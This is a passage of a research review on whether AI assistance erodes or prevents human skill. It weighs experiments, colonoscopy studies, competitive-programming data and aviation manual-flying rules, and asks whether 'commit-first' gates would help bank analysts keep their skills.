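*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026; senior author Rachit Dubey) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. The AI had the correct solution to each problem, so wrong answers can't explain the results. The paper has since passed peer review, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your* (2026).

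In the first two experiments, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, so the researchers could count how often people gave up.

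| Final test, without AI | People analysed | Solved, after practice alone | Solved, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice alone | Skipped, after practice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that threshold by copying. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, though the difference in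 skipping was not.

Lower scores after AI use could reflect less skill or less willingness to try. Counting only the problems people attempted gives a rough way to separate the two. In the reading experiment, people who had practised alone solved about 90% of the problems they attempted, and people who had used AI solved about 83%, so the gap falls from 13 points to 7. Giving up may account for about half of the original gap. Participants received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, whereas an analyst who has to defend a memo to a credit committee has more reason to persist.

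Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the AI. On the final test, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while the 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also practised alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, and those who didn't use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short pretest showed no significant difference between the groups. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, so their higher score than those who asked for answers is not clear evidence that hints helped.

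### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people in a situation closer to the analyst's. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could ask a GPT-4o-based assistant for help, and it was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, was told to finish as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

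The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

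The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Reviewers at approval gates need the same ability to find faults in what an AI has written. The experiment suggests that people who learn a subject by delegating the work to AI may be worst at reviewing that work.

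Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
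| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

This comparison is only correlational because people chose how to use the AI, and the best result comes from two participants. It still gives a reason to doubt that seeing the AI's work first always prevents learning. Those two participants started much like the ones who delegated everything, but then asked the AI questions about the code. An approval gate that got analysts to do the same might teach them more than one where they only click to approve. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to each way of working.

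### Time alone in a logic puzzle

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues influenced how much people used AI by charging for it. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked without AI for about 8 minutes, then had a 20-minute phase in which some could buy help, then worked without AI again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points earned money. The analysis covered 124 adults with university degrees.

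People made an average of 6.7 requests when help was easy to get and 3.3 when it was harder to get. All three groups improved with practice. From the first phase to the last, the number of correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with harder-to-get help and 1.32 with easy-to-get help. This order would be expected if making help less convenient protects practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between easy-to-get help and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had easy-to-get help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

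Wu and colleagues also measured each person's "solo share", the fraction of time spent on a puzzle before the first request for help. People with a higher solo share gained more skill. One more minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. The number of requests did not predict skill gains after adjustment for starting ability. A person who thought for two minutes and then asked for three hints could therefore learn more than one who asked for a single hint immediately.

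A commit-first gate would raise solo share. But participants in this experiment chose their own solo share, and Wu and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero. People who like puzzles may both think longer before asking for help and improve faster. A gate would require everyone to spend time before getting help, including people who would just wait instead of thinking.

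The experiment also shows that people's results with AI can overstate how well they will do without it. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who had not.

### Early or late access to the AI

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) came closer to testing a commit-first rule. Its 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it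 or none of it.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory, for up to seven points.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
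|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With only 10 minutes, people who started alone and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays, significantly worse than those who had it from the start. Many said they had no time to use it properly. With 30 minutes the order reversed, and people who started alone scored about a point higher. The reversal was statistically significant, but none of the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes was. Late access may have helped when people had enough time, but the evidence that it hurt under time pressure is firmer. For a bank, this is a reason not to put a commit-first gate in front of a loan officer who has 3 minutes for a case that needs 8.

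The early and late groups both had the chatbot for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest. If late access is better, the order of the work matters as well as the amount people do alone. A clearer benefit of late access was that, given 30 minutes, the late group wrote less one-sided essays than people without AI, while making about as many arguments. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the company's offer until they got the chatbot, then added arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's responses.

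The late condition was not a commit-first gate because participants did not have to record a decision before the chatbot became available. They could have spent the first 20 minutes reading and then asked the AI what to think. The essay scores measure aided performance, except in the group without AI. Only the questions after the essay tested every group without AI. On recall of the seven documents, the group with constant access did significantly worse than the group without AI, and the late group fell in between. This recall measure does not test judgment in a new case.

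### Trying the problem first

Zhi and colleagues report that in a maths experiment by Kumar and colleagues, AI explanations improved later test results most when students had tried the practice problems before seeing the explanations. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of AI in academic fields, describes what is apparently the same experiment. Participants either saw the answer before each practice problem or tried the problem first, and those who received AI explanations did better on the test than those who saw only the correct answers. People who saw the answer first and got an explanation from a standard model scored 85% to 90% in practice but only 50% to 55% on the test.

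This is the most direct support for commit-first in the learning experiments, and it is consistent with the generation effect. But the participants were doing maths exercises with one correct answer, which they saw after their attempt. A credit analyst who commits to a ratio then sees only the AI's version, which may be wrong.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) used a true commit-first design, in which data science students had to write a hint for a piece of faulty code before they saw the AI's hint, and could then write a new one. This took the students longer than the other arrangements, as expected. But each group had only 15 to 20 students, and a better hint written with the AI's version on the screen would not be evidence that students had become better at writing hints without AI.

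No randomised trial seems to have imposed a commit-first gate and then tested people without AI days or weeks later, although it would be easy to miss one in a literature that grows every month. The case that commit-first gates preserve skill therefore rests on shorter experiments and studies of similar practices.

### When AI improves later unaided work

Access to AI can also improve learning. Fan, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 students an AI assistant, then tested both groups under supervision without it. The students who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The difference between these two uses is again correlational, but access was randomly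 assigned, so the overall gain contradicts any claim that access to AI always reduces learning.

Another trial in Fan's review, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), reversed the usual roles. Its 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy, and the AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A bank could do the same by having the analyst write the memo and the AI criticise it. That would resemble a commit-first gate, except that the AI would comment on her work instead of supplying its own answer.

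Novices need feedback specific enough to act on. In a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan also reviews, students who received specific directions had almost three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only reflective questions. Combining the two led to the most revision. The result suggests that a gate made up only of reflective questions may leave a first-year analyst stuck, although revising more does not necessarily mean learning more.

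Smaller changes to an AI assistant may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who practised with an AI scored 62% on a later unaided test, compared with 65% for people without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers added feedback that prompted people to monitor their own learning, participants asked the AI for fewer solutions and had 1.5 times the odds of getting a test question right (95% interval 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes no effect). *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that encourages people to ask an AI more specific questions. Its users remembered more a week later than users of a baseline system, but did not report becoming better at regulating their own learning.

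Other delayed results are less encouraging. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) gave people in three countries help with checking facts. A week later, no form of help had produced a lasting improvement in their ability to tell true claims from false ones, and people who had used a chatbot may have got worse. In the study with the longest delay in Fan's review, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

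These results are easier to reconcile if learning depends on who does the thinking. AI helped when it explained a concept or assessed someone's attempt, and did harm when it supplied the finished work. Fan considers this explanation a strong candidate but not established. Researchers have randomised the type of AI people get, but not how much of the thinking they do. With the same tool, one person may work hard while another copies its answers.

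### What short experiments say about experienced workers

Most of these experiments lasted between ten minutes and a few hours, and most involved students or people learning something new. They are therefore better evidence about never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than about deskilling (losing one). A first-year analyst who learns credit assessment from AI drafts is in much the same position as a programmer learning Trio with an assistant that can write the code. A banker with twenty years' experience already knows how to treat the sale of a warehouse, and experiments this short cannot show whether she will forget.

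The fraction experiments do not fill this gap, because adults who already know some arithmetic do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group had just lost a tool without warning, so the results may reflect a missed warm-up or a drop in motivation. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

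Experience does not seem to protect people when the material is new. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The subgroups were small, but the pattern fits Greengrass's suggestion that senior professionals can be novices on unfamiliar cases.

Workers also see the same gate many more times than participants in an experiment do, which gives approval fatigue time to set in. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, raises as an open question the further risk that professionals who reflect only when software prompts them may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted and come to depend on the gate. An unaided test could detect this loss only if the researchers removed the gate along with the AI.

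## Observations of professionals who work with AI for months or years

Researchers who follow experienced professionals at work can look for deskilling that short experiments cannot detect, because they can measure what people do on days when the AI is off. But they seldom control who uses the AI or what else changes, so every result has rival explanations. None of the studies below includes a judgment gate like one a bank might put in front of a credit memo, and the closest example is a set of programming contests that exclude AI.

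### Polish doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen.

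The centres were part of a trial of AI in cancer screening and introduced the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations done in the roughly three months before the introduction with those done in the roughly three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

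Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. Advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

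The fall was very uneven. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and by about 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after AI was introduced would have been about 26.4%, so they account for roughly two thirds of the fall.

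Unusually high results tend to move back towards the average even when nothing has changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the two leading centres. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall across all four, since they were included because they had joined the trial, not because of high results that autumn.

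### What else changed that winter

More of the patients in the second period were men (45% compared with 38%), which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the reason for the examination was missing from more than a third of the records, so the adjustment may have missed other differences between patients.

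Workload is a more serious problem. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, which Budzyń and colleagues list as a possible confounder. The increase came mainly after Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had less urgent reasons for an examination. The doctors may also have hurried more, although the suspension of screening presumably reduced their other work. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would help to show whether they hurried.

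The examinations done with AI give a further reason to doubt that the doctors lost unaided skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% they had reached before they had AI, though this difference could be chance. A change in patients or a heavier workload would lower the detection rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower the rate without AI.

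Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. Many randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, the comparison groups in those trials performed below their normal standard, and the trials overstated the benefit of AI. On this reading, the Polish doctors lost 6 points of unaided performance and regained about 3 when they used AI.

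*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study. That study's comparison runs from autumn into winter, and the review lists seasonal variation and other time trends among the remaining explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the periods short, and that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so little time. This argument also counts against their own interpretation, because three months would then be a short time for AI to erode those skills.

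In the second period, the date determined which cases were done with AI, so doctors could not choose to do the easy or hard ones without it. The cases with and without AI in that period should therefore have been similar. However, the 6-point fall comes from comparing patients seen before the introduction with patients seen after it, and this method of assignment did not apply to that comparison. The doctors could also see whether the system was on, and may have looked less carefully when it was off.

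In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the study, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, three of the study's authors later answered several letters to the journal, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed better trials to determine whether the effect was real. They also pointed to similar effects elsewhere, such as the decline in pilots' manual skills.

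### Too little practice or too little attention

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off, a form of unaided interval. The Polish centres already had such intervals in the second period, when doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without AI. If the fall was real and AI caused it, working without AI on nearly half of cases did not prevent it. However, the trial had set up the days without AI to test the AI, and nothing suggests that doctors used them to practise or received feedback on what they had missed.

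The size of the fall also makes lack of practice an unlikely cause. In Caosun and Aral's model, if doctors use AI on 53% of cases for three months and skill adjusts at the usual speed (k = 0.3 a year), skill falls by about 4%. The Polish detection rate fell by 21% of its starting value. Skill would have to adjust almost seven times as fast to fall that much. The comparison is rough because a detection rate is only a crude stand-in for skill in the model.

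Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to relying on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

Practice can help a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like, but one who still knows and has stopped searching the edges of the screen needs something that makes her search. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing as one possibility. Nobody tested a gate at these centres, so the study can't show whether one would have worked.

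### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came to a different result. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

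The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' rate was still higher than at the start, at 36.3%, but doctors with higher detection rates did a larger share of the group's examinations in the last phase. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

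Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured doctors at different points in their use of AI. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI mainly makes people less attentive, the effect could fade after they stop using it, and both results could be right. An analyst at a bank might then do worst on the occasional day when the drafting system is down, but recover if it stayed down.

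Two other explanations could reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to depend on it. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, while the Polish one counts adenomas of any size. A decline limited to small growths would show up more clearly in Poland, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas there.

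The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group's last phase came on average 17 months after its first, and new doctors would normally improve in that time. Any failure to improve could be an effect of AI, but the trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't establish this.

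In another study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster, while those with low rates did not change significantly. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. The case that AI deskills experienced doctors therefore still depends on one study, which later work has not confirmed.

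### Programmers who must qualify without AI

Competitive programmers are a much larger sample, and they face a gate of sorts. On the website Codeforces, people practise on programming problems and enter contests that give them a chess-style rating. They can use AI while they practise. Codeforces has banned it in rated contests since September 2024 but does not enforce the ban. Two older competitions are much stricter: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individuals. In both, contestants must get through qualifying rounds to reach the finals, which are supervised and held without AI.

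These gates apply to people rather than to pieces of work. A contestant has to show what she can do alone before advancing, much as a bank might require analysts to pass an unaided exam before promotion. A judgment gate stops every case, including those handled by people who have already proved their skill.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and matched 2,480 of them to the contestants in the two finals. Since the website does not record who uses AI, Yao looked for traces that AI use might leave in practice:

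- solving more problems at the first attempt,
- making fewer attempts per solved problem,
- retrying less often within 30 minutes of a failure.

People who write their own code usually submit it, find a bug and try again, while those who submit an AI's solution often pass the first time. If the AI's solution fails, they may struggle to repair code they did not write. Yao combined the three traces into one score, called "AI-style" below, which does not confirm that someone used AI.

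A programmer who had become more careful could leave the same traces. Yao checked whether the score just measured skill and found that higher-rated users had slightly lower scores before AI was available, which suggests it did not. Other checks make it less clear that AI caused the change. Newer users practised in a more AI-style way than longer-standing ones, but there was no jump when ChatGPT appeared. People who had joined shortly before AI tools existed looked the same as later arrivals at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the newest and earliest users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been less likely to supply a correct first attempt. Yao therefore describes the change in practice without attributing it to AI alone.

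### Weaker gains outside the gate and better scores inside

Yao then compared how much users' ratings rose after ChatGPT's release. Among users who appeared in neither final, those with more AI-style practice gained less. An AI-style practice score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 points for all users. Among finalists, the association was weak and could have been zero.

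The table shows how many rating points were associated with each extra unit of the score, grouped by when people entered their first rated contest. One standard deviation of the score is about 1.5 units.

| First rated contest | Not in the finals | In the finals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

The gap between the columns is widest for the newest users, who had AI tools available for almost all of their competitive careers. One would expect this if AI-style practice often means letting the AI do the work and people who practise that way rarely qualify. But the newest group included only 260 finalists, and their estimate of +13.7 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

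The comparison has other weaknesses. Yao could score only users who kept practising, and 43% of the finalists dropped out of the sample, compared with 34% of the others. In the worst case, this difference alone could explain nearly all of the gap between the two groups. When Yao loosened the activity requirement as far as possible, finalists with more AI-style practice also gained significantly less.

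Within the ICPC, the relationship was reversed. Among the newest entrants, those whose practice had become more AI-style since before ChatGPT were on teams that solved slightly more problems in the 2023 to 2025 finals. A change one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This estimate is based on 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates. Yao's main test found a significant difference between the newest and oldest entrants, but it was no longer significant under the most cautious method of calculating uncertainty. The Olympiad results were in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

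Yao also measured practice differently for the two findings, using how AI-style a person's practice was after ChatGPT for ratings and how much it had changed for the ICPC. When Yao applied the second measure to ratings, users whose practice had changed more did not gain less. The contrast between worse results outside the gate and better results inside it is therefore less direct than it appears.

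### Training people or selecting them

If people who pass an unaided test have more skill than people who don't, the test may have led them to practise, or it may only have picked out those who already had the skill. Yao calls the first explanation anticipation and the second intrinsic traits, and says the data fit either.

An invented example shows why they are hard to separate. A bank has 100 trainees who all use the drafting system. Forty use it to check their own work and would score 80 on an unaided test. The other 60 copy its drafts and would score 50, so the average would be 62. The bank then introduces a test with a pass mark of 70.

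- **The test only selects.** The same 40 people pass, with an average of 80. The average for all 100 trainees is still 62.
- **The test also trains.** Thirty of the copiers hear about it in advance, start doing their own analysis and reach 80. Now 70 people pass, again with an average of 80, and the average for all 100 rises to 71.

If the bank looks only at the people who passed, it sees 80 in both cases. To find out whether the test trained anyone, it has to measure everybody, including those who fail or leave, and compare them with similar trainees who faced no test. Yao's finalists are like the people who passed. AI-style practice can look harmless among them because anyone who delegated her practice to AI and learned little from it would probably have failed to qualify for the finals.

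Yao's simple model indicates when a gate could train people. A person practises if

V × P − κ > 0,

where V is what passing is worth to her, P is her chance of passing if she practises, and κ (kappa) is the cost of the effort. If promotion is worth 10 and practice gives her a 30% chance, she will practise only if the effort costs her less than 3. The model assumes that people who let the AI do everything learn nothing and cannot pass. It follows that a very hard gate would do little for weak trainees, because their chance of passing is too small to repay the effort. These may be the people at greatest risk of never-skilling.

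Selection is enough for some purposes, such as hiring. A bank can use an unaided test to find out which applicants can read a set of accounts, which a portfolio of AI-assisted memos no longer shows. In Yao's words, "what a gate restores is the signal, not the skill". But a bank that wants its current staff to keep their skills needs the gate to train them, and the programming study provides no evidence that it would.

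A judgment gate could train people in a way that an entrance test can't, because it makes them practise on every case they handle. It could also affect who does the work. If analysts who dislike doing their own calculations move to departments without a commit-first gate, the remaining analysts will look more skilled, and the bank may credit the gate with improving their skills. A manager who assigns only the strongest analysts to work with the gate would create the same false impression. Yao suggests studying places that introduce or remove such gates, which would show what happens to people who did not choose them.

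### Chess players who choose their feedback

Self-selection also complicates studies of people who can ask for AI feedback whenever they like. In *Who Benefits from AI? Self-Selection, Skill Gap, and the Hidden Costs of AI Feedback*, Riedl and Bogert (2026) tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time. According to de Jong's summary, players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with the feedback. The main difficulty in interpreting this pattern is that players who made different choices may also have differed in other ways that affected their improvement.

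As in the experiments where people chose how to use AI, players who ask for an analysis of their games may be those who would improve anyway. When they ask also matters, because a lost game is more likely to contain a mistake they can learn from than an easy win. If strong players ask more often, or at more useful moments, giving everyone the same feedback tool could widen the gap between strong and weak players.

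A gate would take some of these choices away from people. For example, a bank could require analysts to compare their own ratio with the AI's on every tenth memo. But if the players who gained from feedback did so because they were curious about their mistakes, analysts who are required to look at feedback may gain less. De Jong adds that this kind of research has focused on how people rely on AI over time and has not established whether they keep their ability to reason independently.

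An earlier generation of chess software had a more clearly positive effect. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, and they cannot use it in tournaments. This differs from an AI that drafts a credit memo, which does the analyst's own work.

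### Support agents during an outage

Not all the evidence from workplaces points to lost skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied call-centre agents who had an AI assistant. The assistant raised productivity most among new and less skilled agents. Yao reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

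An outage is a useful natural test because agents don't choose when it happens, so they can't save the easy chats for it. It also resembles a situation that worries banks, in which staff suddenly have to work without the software. The result suggests that people can learn from an AI that helps them do their jobs, even if it wasn't designed as a tutor.

This evidence has two limits. Agents get faster with experience even without AI, so only improvement beyond that ordinary rate counts as learning from the assistant. Speed also doesn't measure quality. An agent may have memorised good answers to common questions, which is a useful skill, and still be unable to solve a new problem. Memorised answers help agents because customers are likely to repeat many questions, but a first-year credit analyst who remembers fifty old memos still has to notice the warehouse sale in the next one.

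Results are more mixed in work with more varied cases. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, though more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, a bank that tracked only its trainees' average score would see no change while some of them fell behind.

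Yao also mentions a study of hospital emergency departments by Sundaresan and Güler (2025), in which adopting a tool that recommends decisions was associated with flatter learning curves, meaning that people improved less with experience. This pattern is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

### The studies side by side

The last column gives the main reason to doubt that AI, or a gate, caused the result.

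| Study | People | Length | Measure without AI | Gate | Main threat to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | About 6 months | Adenomas found on days without AI | None, but 47% of later cases were unaided | Patients and workload changed when AI arrived |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 7 of them inexperienced | Up to 3.5 years | Polyps found after AI was removed | None | Doctors gain experience over time, and small samples could hide a loss |
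| Okumura and colleagues | Doctors performing colonoscopies | 3 years | Detection without AI | None | Ordinary learning over three years |
| Yao | 10,419 competitive programmers | 8 years | Scores in supervised contests; ratings only partly | Qualifying rounds without AI | AI use is inferred, and the gate may only select |
| Riedl and Bogert | Chess players | Repeated use over time | Independent reasoning not isolated, according to de Jong | None | Players chose their own feedback |
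| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Call-centre agents | Months | Speed during AI outages | None | Ordinary experience also makes agents faster |
| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers | 3 months | A later task without AI | None | The average hides gains and losses among juniors |

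## Required manual practice in aviation

Airlines relied on automation for decades before banks and hospitals began using AI, so they have had longer to learn how supervising a machine affects people. Autopilots rarely fail, but when one does, a pilot may have to take over at once. Pilots also take regular simulator tests, some of which require flying by hand. Manual flying is therefore the closest working example of an unaided interval, although much of it is less compulsory than people outside aviation tend to assume.

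### What the US regulator requires and what it recommends

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013) is a one-page safety alert from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It encouraged airlines to promote hand flying after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automated systems "could lead to degradation" of a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. It suggested practising when workload was low and asked airlines to make sure that pilots on flights with relief crews also got to practise.

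The FAA's alert set no minimum amount of manual flying. The FAA wrote only that automation could let pilots' skills erode, but an essay in Social Europe that compares office work to aviation states that it had.

A binding rule followed in November 2013, requiring airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including departures and arrivals, slow flight, and recovery from a stall or a bounced landing. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016).

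The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the FAA lists as active, gives more detailed guidance. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's condition. Like the 2013 alert, the guidance is not legally binding.

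| Manual flying in US airlines | Status |
|---|---|
| Take-off and first climb, normally up to 500 feet | Required, unless the FAA has approved earlier use of the autopilot |
| Listed manoeuvres in training | Required |
| Further hand flying on ordinary flights | Recommended, at the captain's discretion |
| A fixed quota, such as ten hours a month | Advised against without validated scientific evidence |

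The last row matters most to anyone copying aviation. The table gives no tested figure that would justify a bank's requiring analysts to write one memo in ten without AI, rather than one in five or one in fifty. The FAA prefers to leave the amount of manual flying to airlines and captains, who then need both the opportunity and the inclination to switch the automation off.

### Whether airlines followed the advice

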